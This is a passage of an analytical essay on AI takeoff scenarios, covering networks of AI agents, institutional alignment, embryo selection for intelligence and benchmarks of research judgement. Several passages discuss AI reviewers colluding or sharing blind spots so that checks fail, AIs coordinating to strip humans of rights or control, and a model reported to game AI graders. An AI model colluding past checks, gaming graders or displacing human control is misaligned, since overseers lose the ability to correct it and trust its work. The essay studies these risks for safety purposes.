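The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because each can do things that no individual can. Another of his examples was Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management in which workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process found better ways to do their own part.

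Weyl is right if superintelligence means doing what no individual can do. But a corporation's employees still think at human speed. Yudkowsky listed other reasons why humanity achieves less than we might expect from its size. Most people aren't scientists, scientists duplicate one another's work, and bureaucracies waste some of the results. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as civilisation devotes to AI research. That estimate is speculative, but we clearly can't learn much from existing institutions about how fast a society of machines could become more capable.

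### The society-of-thought experiment

The claim that AI models debate with themselves comes from an experiment by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). They gave six models 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The other four were ordinary chat models.

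Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in the reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling different views. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart's to include questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to include shifts in perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. These comparisons adjust for the longer output of reasoning models.

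The researchers tested whether Gemini could tell voices apart by giving it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. Gemini is therefore reasonably good at distinguishing speakers in real conversations, but this doesn't show that the voices in a model's reasoning are separate in any deeper sense.

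The researchers then intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with surprise or realisation, as in "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

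Most of this gain doesn't seem to come from conversation in general. Strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Surprise may simply make a model recheck its work, and the model did check its answers much more often. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, checking, backtracking and similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain. But those measures leave the rest unexplained, and it need not be due to debate.

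They also trained small models on the number game, and conversational behaviour increased even though they rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. Models that had first learned from examples of dialogue improved faster than those that had learned from monologues. After 40 training steps, the dialogue-trained models were 38% accurate and the monologue-trained models 28%. In a second family of models, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. A model with no such preparation also became more conversational and eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one, but its different approaches mostly competed, and it rarely reconciled them.

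These results are good evidence that questioning and disagreement help a model reason, but they aren't evidence that many separate minds are needed, because both happened inside single models. If one model can supply its own critics, it may be able to get much of the benefit of a group. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion. A better test of the plural account would give the same computing power to one strong model and to a group of different models, and compare how many problems each solved.

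### General intelligence from a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider agents that really are separate. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that can together do what none of them can do alone. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them.

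The main argument is that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. Shared communication standards already let agents find and use one another's tools. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network will grow slowly, much as the normal-technology account predicts. If it becomes easy, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. Capability could also jump without any new model if somebody introduced a better way to divide up the work.

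It might be hard to tell when a patchwork AGI has emerged, because nobody releases it the way a developer releases a single model, which can be tested first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

The case for a patchwork has weakened since they made it. They noted that most models couldn't reliably complete software tasks that take people three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a single model could probably write the whole financial report. Agents may still specialise because it is cheaper, but general ability seems less likely to appear first in a network.

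### Whether people would keep their place

Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop". This is a reasonable goal, but their argument doesn't show that it will happen. Suppose a project needs one hour of work by machines and then waits 24 hours for a person's approval. Without the approval step, the project would finish 25 times faster. Companies that compete on speed would be tempted to drop the step wherever it seemed unnecessary.

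Yudkowsky argued that even a global takeoff could leave people out, because AIs could trade improvements with one another but couldn't install them in human brains. Investing in people would then be like smuggling goods into North Korea to open a shop there. It might be possible, but anyone who wanted a good return would invest elsewhere.

Hanson thought the law would protect people because AIs would rely on the same legal system for their own property, so attacking humans' rights would put the AIs' own rights at risk. Yudkowsky replied that AIs able to inspect one another's code could coordinate to remove only the humans' rights. Hanson's argument is stronger while AIs have many owners with conflicting interests and can't easily verify one another's promises, and weaker if most of them are copies of a few models. People could also keep their property and still lose influence, as institutions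 gradually stop depending on them.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a case in between, in which agents set the goals and hire people for specialised or physical tasks. Such a society would include humans, as Evans and colleagues predict, but the humans would not be in charge. Human control therefore depends less on how many people take part than on whether they can change the goals or stop the work.

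### Safety and responsibility among many agents

A plural takeoff is safer in one clear way, because making only some of the AIs friendly could still help. Yudkowsky thought that in a global takeoff, even one friendly AI among a million cooperating ones might secure a millionth of the universe for human purposes, whereas in a local takeoff everything depends on the goals of the winning AI. Somebody would still have to solve the technical problem of making an AI friendly before takeoff.

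Drexler expects a further advantage from having AIs check one another. He thinks developers can prevent collusion by training the systems differently from one another, giving them opposing roles and limiting their communication. This is plausible inside one organisation, which can control which systems communicate. It is much harder in an open economy, where agents from thousands of companies have to communicate to do business.

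Checks also work much less well if the checkers make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous plans and their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous plan in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they are copies with identical blind spots, one in ten does. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model may coordinate more easily and have fewer conflicting goals, so the similarity that makes a group of agents efficient can also make its internal checks much weaker.

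Responsibility is also harder to assign, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". If an agent hires another, which buys data from a third, and the final decision harms someone, each owner can say their own agent worked as intended. A plural system is probably better at preventing a takeover by one AI but worse at preventing harms that no single party caused.

### Institutional alignment

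To prepare, Evans and colleagues recommend institutional alignment, which means making AI safe through roles, rules and checks among agents as well as by training each one. Developers now commonly train models on human ratings of their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of interacting agents. Human societies don't depend on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom, for example, works because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them.

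They apply the same idea to government. A labour department's AI could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and an AI working for the courts could check whether the executive branch's risk assessments were constitutional. Without such AIs, they warn, financial regulators will have to use spreadsheets to detect collusion among AI trading systems.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The markets would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and a person would check important outputs before they took effect. These restrictions are stricter than what Evans and colleagues have in mind, and they conflict with the commercial reasons for using agents. A trading agent that can't reach the financial system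 has little use, so companies would constantly press for exceptions.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that researchers developed most current safety methods with a single powerful AI in mind. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, calls for monitoring that can detect general intelligence in networks too, and for certification that doesn't penalise those who comply. It adds that even a single highly capable AI would have to deal with other agents, people and institutions. Institutional alignment could therefore be useful even if Unity is true, unless the leading AI became so capable that nothing else could check it.

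The courtroom analogy leaves out enforcement. A judge's role constrains the judge partly because others can overturn a ruling or remove the judge from office. An AI auditor would similarly need someone able to act on its findings, as well as access to the system it audits and enough ability to understand it. Governments could start by buying auditing models from developers other than those that built the systems being audited. They could also require every agent that spends money or signs contracts to have a legally responsible owner and to keep records of the agents it gives work to.

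## Making people smarter before or alongside machines

Intelligence amplification means improving human abilities through tools, training or biology, rather than building independent machine minds. If it works well enough, the Order assumption is false, because people change before machines do or at the same time. Some writers see amplification as its own route to superhuman intelligence, while others want it mainly so that smarter people can work out how to control AI.

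### Licklider, Engelbart and Vinge

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He recorded his own work and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time was spent preparing to think, by finding information or plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this while people set the goals and judged the results. Even if the computer did its part instantly, he would have worked only about 6.7 times as fast, because the other 15% of his time would still be needed.

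Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little problem-solving of military importance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued that what people can do depends on their language, tools, methods and training, and that people can redesign all of these together. He wanted the researchers who built the new tools to be the first to use them, so that each improvement would help them make the next. He later distinguished between a group's ordinary work, its efforts to improve that work, and its efforts to get better at improving. For a car maker, these might be building cars, redesigning the assembly line, and finding faster ways to test new assembly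 lines. Engelbart thought organisations neglected the third kind of work.

Tools that make people smarter create a feedback loop, because people can use them to build better tools. Engelbart's laboratory demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing in 1968, and most office workers now use all three. But US productivity has grown only slowly since then, so this loop has produced modest returns so far.

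Vinge thought in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because "in humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved". He suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and networks that make a group more effective than its members. He also thought the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list and might lead to the singularity first.

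Vinge had hoped that making people smarter would offer a safer approach, but in the end he was sure only that these projects deserved consideration. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has made humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human.

### Could smarter people set off an explosion?

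In *SRG 4*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant rewrote Good's argument about machines so that it described an "ultraintelligent person" who could produce even better people. Another objected that nobody, however clever, has time to master every field, as Good's definition requires.

The larger problem is generation time, because a genetically enhanced person needs 20 to 30 years to grow up and train before helping to design the next generation. If generations were 25 years apart and each doubled the world's research output, output would grow by 2.8% a year, roughly as fast as the world economy already grows. Because each round takes at least 20 years, the process also fails Ord's condition for a vertical asymptote, however large the gain per round.

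Enhanced people could still start a fast takeoff by building better AI, but then the fast part would happen in computers.

### Software, brain interfaces and emulation

Software is the only one of these methods that large numbers of healthy adults can use now. Koon (2025), in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence*, proposes AI tools that improve the user's reasoning. They would offer relevant facts, opposing arguments and ways of approaching a problem, but leave the conclusion to the user. One reason for building such tools is that courses in critical thinking give only moderate or inconsistent improvements, and people may need the skills years later on a problem unlike any in the course. A tool could help them when they are making the decision. Koon gives no measurements of how much such tools improve reasoning.

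Brain interfaces connect a computer directly to the nervous system. Vinge estimated that a link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but would need an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reasons for doubting that interfaces would lead to superintelligence. Surgery is risky, eyes and ears already take in information very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. People also couldn't easily download one another's knowledge, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

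Medical results so far fit Bostrom's view. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that an implant had let a woman with paralysis communicate at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. People normally converse at about 160 words a minute. Such an implant could transform the life of someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would gain nothing from it.

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram alone also doesn't specify how each neuron behaves. If emulation worked, people could copy an emulated brain and run it faster, so takeoff would still happen inside computers, but with minds that began as human.

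### Choosing the best of several embryos

Genetic selection is the method of making people smarter with the clearest numerical estimates. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs and later transfers an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a company can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as IQ. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

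In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses their results, they assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Under that assumption, choosing the best of ten embryos adds an average of 11.5 points compared with choosing one at random.

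This figure comes from order statistics, the mathematics of the largest or smallest of several random draws. For a bell curve, the best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5. A more general formula allows for imperfect scores:

gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × e(n)

Here 15 is the population standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of IQ variation that the score predicts through the child's own genes. Dividing by two accounts for siblings having only half the population's genetic variation. The term e(n) is how far above the mean the best of n draws is on average, in standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to an R² of 50%.

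| Embryos | e(n) | Gain if R² = 50% | Gain if R² = 14% | Gain if R² = 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Selecting the best of 1,000 embryos raises intelligence only about twice as much as selecting the best of ten. The thousandth embryo has a one in 1,000 chance of being the best so far, and even if it is, it usually beats the previous best by very little.

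The two lower values of R² come from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. It gives 4.9% as the accuracy of the scores then available and 14% as the ceiling for any score of this kind, based on a large study of siblings. The ceiling may be somewhat too low, because short intelligence tests are noisy. If the tests were only 60% reliable, the 14% would become 23%, and the gain from ten embryos would rise from about 6 points to 8.

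Real patients would gain less than the figures in the table. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that selecting from ten embryos with the best polygenic score of 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points, but only 0.4 to 0.7 after accounting for how few eggs patients produce and how many embryos fail. *PEStimate*, a model of screening embryos for disease, also found that earlier work had overestimated the benefits by ignoring failed implantation.

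### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought iterated embryo selection could achieve far more:

1. Choose the embryos with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
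4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired, and only then transfer an embryo to a womb.

If each of five rounds added 11.5 points, the total gain would be about 58. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that the score is near-perfect and that each round leaves as much variation as the last. Nobody knows what such a gain would mean in practice, because no test measures people that far above everyone alive. The method also needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people raising them.

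Nobody can yet make usable human eggs or sperm from stem cells. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) reports that the company turned blood cells into stem cells and then into early eggs, but hasn't grown the eggs to maturity. Scientists made usable mouse eggs from skin cells in 2016, and the resulting pups were healthy and fertile, so human eggs have already taken at least ten years longer. There is a similar gap between mice and humans for sperm. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes human cells that began to develop towards sperm after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania transplanted them into mice, but did not mature fully. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) discusses both claims that others have made human sperm in the laboratory and the safety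 problems that remain.

Gene editing might avoid the need for repeated selection. In June 2026, Columbia University researchers reported editing early human embryos with much less chromosome damage than before (D'Agostino, 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). The lead researcher said the technique wasn't ready for reproduction. Using it to raise intelligence would also require knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. A genetic score used for selection can work without this knowledge, because it needs only variants that tend to occur alongside the causal ones.

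### What companies sell in 2026

Companies already sell ordinary embryo selection. D'Agostino reports that Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo on top of the cost of IVF, and that Nucleus Genomics sells a package for about $40,000. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over a random embryo is half that, or about 7 points. By the formula above, this gain requires an R² of about 19%.

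That would be slightly better than the best polygenic scores in King's College London's *what do polygenic scores really predict*, which explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. Most studies of such scores also compare unrelated people, so some of the scores' accuracy may come from differences between families, such as parents' income, which can't help anyone choose between siblings.

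In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said the evidence doesn't support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic embryo screening (Porneso, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, 2026). Most scores come from studies of Europeans and predict less well for other people. In September 2026, a US advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it could predict IQ and other traits (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). The company plans to appeal.

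Embryo selection today would probably add a few IQ points, and only for children of the small number of parents who use IVF and have many embryos to choose from. That gain is real but far too small to lead to superintelligence.

### The argument for enhancing people first

People worried about AI took an early interest in this subject. Shulman co-wrote the paper on embryo selection while he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). Yudkowsky has since argued for halting AI development and using the time to make people smarter. The argument runs roughly as follows:

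1. Nobody knows how to make AI that is far smarter than people safe.
2. Much smarter people could work it out.
3. They would use their abilities for this, and would be careful with AI in the meantime.
4. They can grow up before anyone builds such an AI, if necessary because governments stop its development.
5. People should therefore enhance themselves first and build superhuman AI later.

The second premise is plausible if progress depends on rare insights. But about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, or millions of people worldwide, and very few of them work on AI safety. If more people of that ability would be enough, recruiting them would be much faster than raising them. Enhancement is needed only if the problem is too hard for anyone now alive. In that case, a gain of 6 IQ points wouldn't be enough either, and the plan would depend on iterated selection or extensive editing.

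The third premise is weaker. As a participant in *SRG 4* pointed out, smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas. If enhancement doubles the output of both the people making AI safer and the people making it more powerful, safety is no further ahead. One reply is that foresight matters more in safety, because AI developers can learn from failed experiments, while someone trying to control a superintelligence may get only one attempt. This is a good reason to expect safety to gain more from intelligence, but only if enhanced people choose to work on it.

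Intelligence is also different from wisdom, and Koon notes that even highly intelligent people don't automatically think critically. Parents could try to select embryos for caution as well, but common genetic variants explain only about 6% of the variation in children's behavioural traits, according to a study that *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* cites. Even with a perfect score based on those variants, choosing among ten embryos would raise such a trait by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

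### How long AI would have to wait

The fourth premise has the most serious problem. The AI Futures Project expects AI in 2027 that can replace the best human researchers. A child born that year will not turn 20 until 2047.

The wait is longer for iterated selection. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. The table uses the optimistic assumption that iterated selection will be possible that same year, and includes time for five six-month rounds followed by a pregnancy.

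| Plan | Birth | Ages 20 to 30 | Pause needed from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection now | 2027 | 2047–2057 | 20–30 years |
| Iterated selection from 2033 | 2036 | 2056–2066 | 29–39 years |
| Iterated selection after ten more years of safety checks | 2046 | 2066–2076 | 39–49 years |

By these figures, the enhanced people would have no time to solve the problem once they are adults. AI might speed up the laboratory work, but it can't make a child grow up faster. A working method for enhancing adults would avoid the delay and completely change this argument, but nobody has raised a healthy adult's intelligence by editing brain cells.

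A pause would also become harder to enforce as it went on. If the cost of computing power halved every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $30,000 after 30 years. Governments would have to control chips, and probably research, as well as the largest companies.

The plan therefore consists mostly of a very long pause. If governments could maintain one, ordinary researchers would also have decades to work on safety, and enhancement would be one of several ways to use the time. If they couldn't, selected children would grow up too late to help, and software would be the only kind of amplification likely to matter before superhuman AI.

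### Whether people still add anything to better machines

Amplifying human intelligence with software works only while a person with AI does better than the AI alone. Chess is the longest test of this. The program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. People could therefore still improve on the programs' play at least eight years after the best machine had overtaken them. Programs have since become so strong that human help no longer improves their play.

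Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating things such as text.

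Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person overrules it in 15. If the AI was wrong in five of those 15 and the person corrects them all, but it was right in the other ten, the final score is 85, five lower than the AI's alone. The person helps only by fixing more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the AI's errors become rarer.

More recent medical studies have found either no gain or a large loss compared with using AI alone. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult decisions about patient care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with ordinary reference sources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone.

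Bean and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 members of the public in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Given written descriptions of patients, the AI models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or didn't follow the advice. Better models may ask for the missing details, so this result could soon be out of date, but it shows that a person working with a capable AI can do much worse than the AI alone.

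*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI developed product ideas as good as those of two-person teams without it. But the experiment didn't compare them with AI working alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed.

These experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and AI alone has probably since become the better option for more tasks. People can still contribute if they know facts the AI doesn't, or if the task depends on what they want. Koon's tools, which leave the conclusion to the user, make sense for choosing between medical treatments with different side effects. For a diagnosis that AI gets right more often than people do, withholding its answer would make the result worse. But people who rely on the answer may slowly lose the skill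 to check it.

Employers and governments that count on human oversight could test whether it works by giving the same cases to people alone, AI alone, and both together, including some cases the AI is known to get wrong. If the people don't catch those errors, requiring them to approve every decision slows the process without making it safer.

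## Improving judgement and collective decisions first

Smarter people and smarter machines can still make terrible decisions, so some writers think that judgement should improve first, whether in individuals, in AI systems, or in the groups that decide what to build. If it did, human decisions would improve before machine intelligence took off, which would make the Order assumption false. These accounts are mostly recommendations for a takeoff that people could choose, and few of the writers expect it to happen by default.

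### Intelligence, wisdom and coordination

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems. Wisdom is the ability to judge which problems are worth solving and to notice when to question an assumption. Coordination is the ability of several parties to act together on what they know.

A system can be intelligent without being wise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he reports that most other feedback on the model was also negative.

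Coordination can fail even among people who are intelligent and wise. Suppose ten AI companies each add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A company that stops alone gives up its whole business and lowers the risk only from 20% to 18%. If all ten stopped, the risk would disappear, but no single company can make the others stop.

Something like this may be happening now. According to *DW11's Shortform* (2026), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about the speed of AI development. Although any of them could have slowed down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a few of Anthropic's co-founders, but no chief executives.

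### Leong's wisdom explosion

The most ambitious proposal comes from Chris Leong's prize-winning competition essay, *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*. Leong suggests that AI laboratories should stop aiming for an intelligence explosion and aim for a wisdom explosion instead. Leong defines this as roughly the same process, but with wisdom growing in place of intelligence, and admits that the definition is vague.

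Leong expects an intelligence explosion to end badly because powerful AI spreads, through open-source projects, published research and espionage. Attackers then need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. The leading companies also have to race to keep their lead, which favours reckless ones, because careful ones need time to work out how to act. The case for wisdom as a safer target has four premises:

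1. Wisdom makes it easier to acquire more wisdom.
2. The feedback loop can run through people and AI systems together.
3. The loop needs less powerful models than an intelligence explosion does.
4. Reckless actors are less likely to want such a system, to succeed in building it, or to know what to do with it.

Leong supports the feedback loop by arguing that wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad. This is plausible, but Leong, like Good in his argument about machines, doesn't estimate the size of each gain. Skill at judging advice also has a ceiling. If an organisation judges advice correctly 60% of the time, and each round of learning removes a tenth of its remaining errors, it reaches 64% after one round and 86% after ten, with smaller gains each time. Wisdom involves more than judging advice, so this ceiling doesn't rule out an explosion in wisdom. But Leong thinks the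 wisdom needed to save the world may be only modestly superhuman, in which case steady improvement might be enough.

The loop could also make judgement worse. An organisation that prefers advisers who agree with it will become more confident with every round, and may mistake that confidence for wisdom. Leong thinks the starting requirement is fairly low, mostly a matter of not being too ideological to escape a fixed set of beliefs, but ideological people rarely recognise themselves in that description.

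For the second premise, Leong prefers a cluster of organisations that pool their resources. Safety would then come from a continuing process among many groups rather than from a single decisive act by whoever was ahead, so this version rejects Unity as well as Order. The drawback is a long generation time, because people learn judgement largely from the consequences of their decisions. If those take a year to appear, ten rounds take a decade. Historical cases and simulations would be faster, but people would learn less from them about situations that have no precedent.

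Leong argues for using weaker models because the wisest people don't all have exceptional cognitive "firepower", so a wisdom explosion might be possible sooner, with smaller models that are easier to control. But Leong also notes that OpenAI's o1 model improved its answers by computing for longer, which suggests that good judgement may need a lot of computing power too, and calls the link between small size and control "plausible, but unclear". The analogy with people is also weak, because a wise person of ordinary intelligence still has a human brain and decades of experience, and a small AI model may have nothing equivalent.

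The premise about reckless actors seems least convincing to me. A reckless company may have no interest in wisdom as a whole, but it would surely want accurate forecasts, good strategy and a way to win over regulators. Leong hopes that acquiring the technology might make such actors realise they are being foolish, but concedes that they might simply ignore its advice. If only careful companies follow advice to slow down, the reckless ones gain an advantage.

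Leong also wants responsible actors to use AI to persuade irresponsible ones without manipulating them. AI can persuade people this way. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker who examined some of the model's claims found nearly all of them true.

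But the same ability can serve any cause. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on about 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A developer who cares more about influence than truth therefore has an advantage over honest competitors. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as signs that AI is starting to change what people believe.

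### Training a quality that is hard to score

A deeper problem affects all four premises. Developers can train a model to solve mathematics problems because they can check the answers, but they have no set of correct answers for wisdom. Leong accepts that this makes intelligence much easier to train, but replies that developers can still use simulators and problems with known solutions if they are careful about how. The essay doesn't explain what this care would involve. If developers reward whatever human or AI judges consider wise, they may get a model that is good at sounding wise. Mowshowitz describes a similar failure in Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

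Forecasting is the clearest exception, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80% and 0.20 if they report 100%, so the score rewards honest forecasts. But a forecast about 2040 provides no training signal until 2040, and nobody can collect a large sample of outcomes for a catastrophe that would happen once.

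AI research offers a way to compare judgement that people can score with judgement they can't. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Each model worked on eight open-ended research problems, deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. A separate AI system wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

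The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched that baseline's score using about 43% as much computing power for its experiments, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have not accelerated in the same way, so the speed of improvement depends on the measure used.

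### The TASTE test

Models do much worse when judging research that has no score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have motivated 93 proposals people had written for an Anthropic fellowship. They added some questions of their own, for a total of 45, and the same model wrote 135 new proposals in response. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

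Researchers who had not taken part in that person's discussion agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the models ranged from 41% to 60%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, and its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it used more computing power to reason. This is some evidence against Leong's hope that good judgement needs only modest models, although several other leading models stayed near chance even at their highest reasoning setting.

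Part of the problem was bias. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. That is much worse than guessing, so the model was probably following a misleading rule. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on the pairs that shared one.

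Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. The scores are still precise enough to show that no model reached human level.

The human figure also needs qualification. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had been able to talk to each other while the models had not. One of the authors conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test also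 measures agreement with researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to find out which were better.

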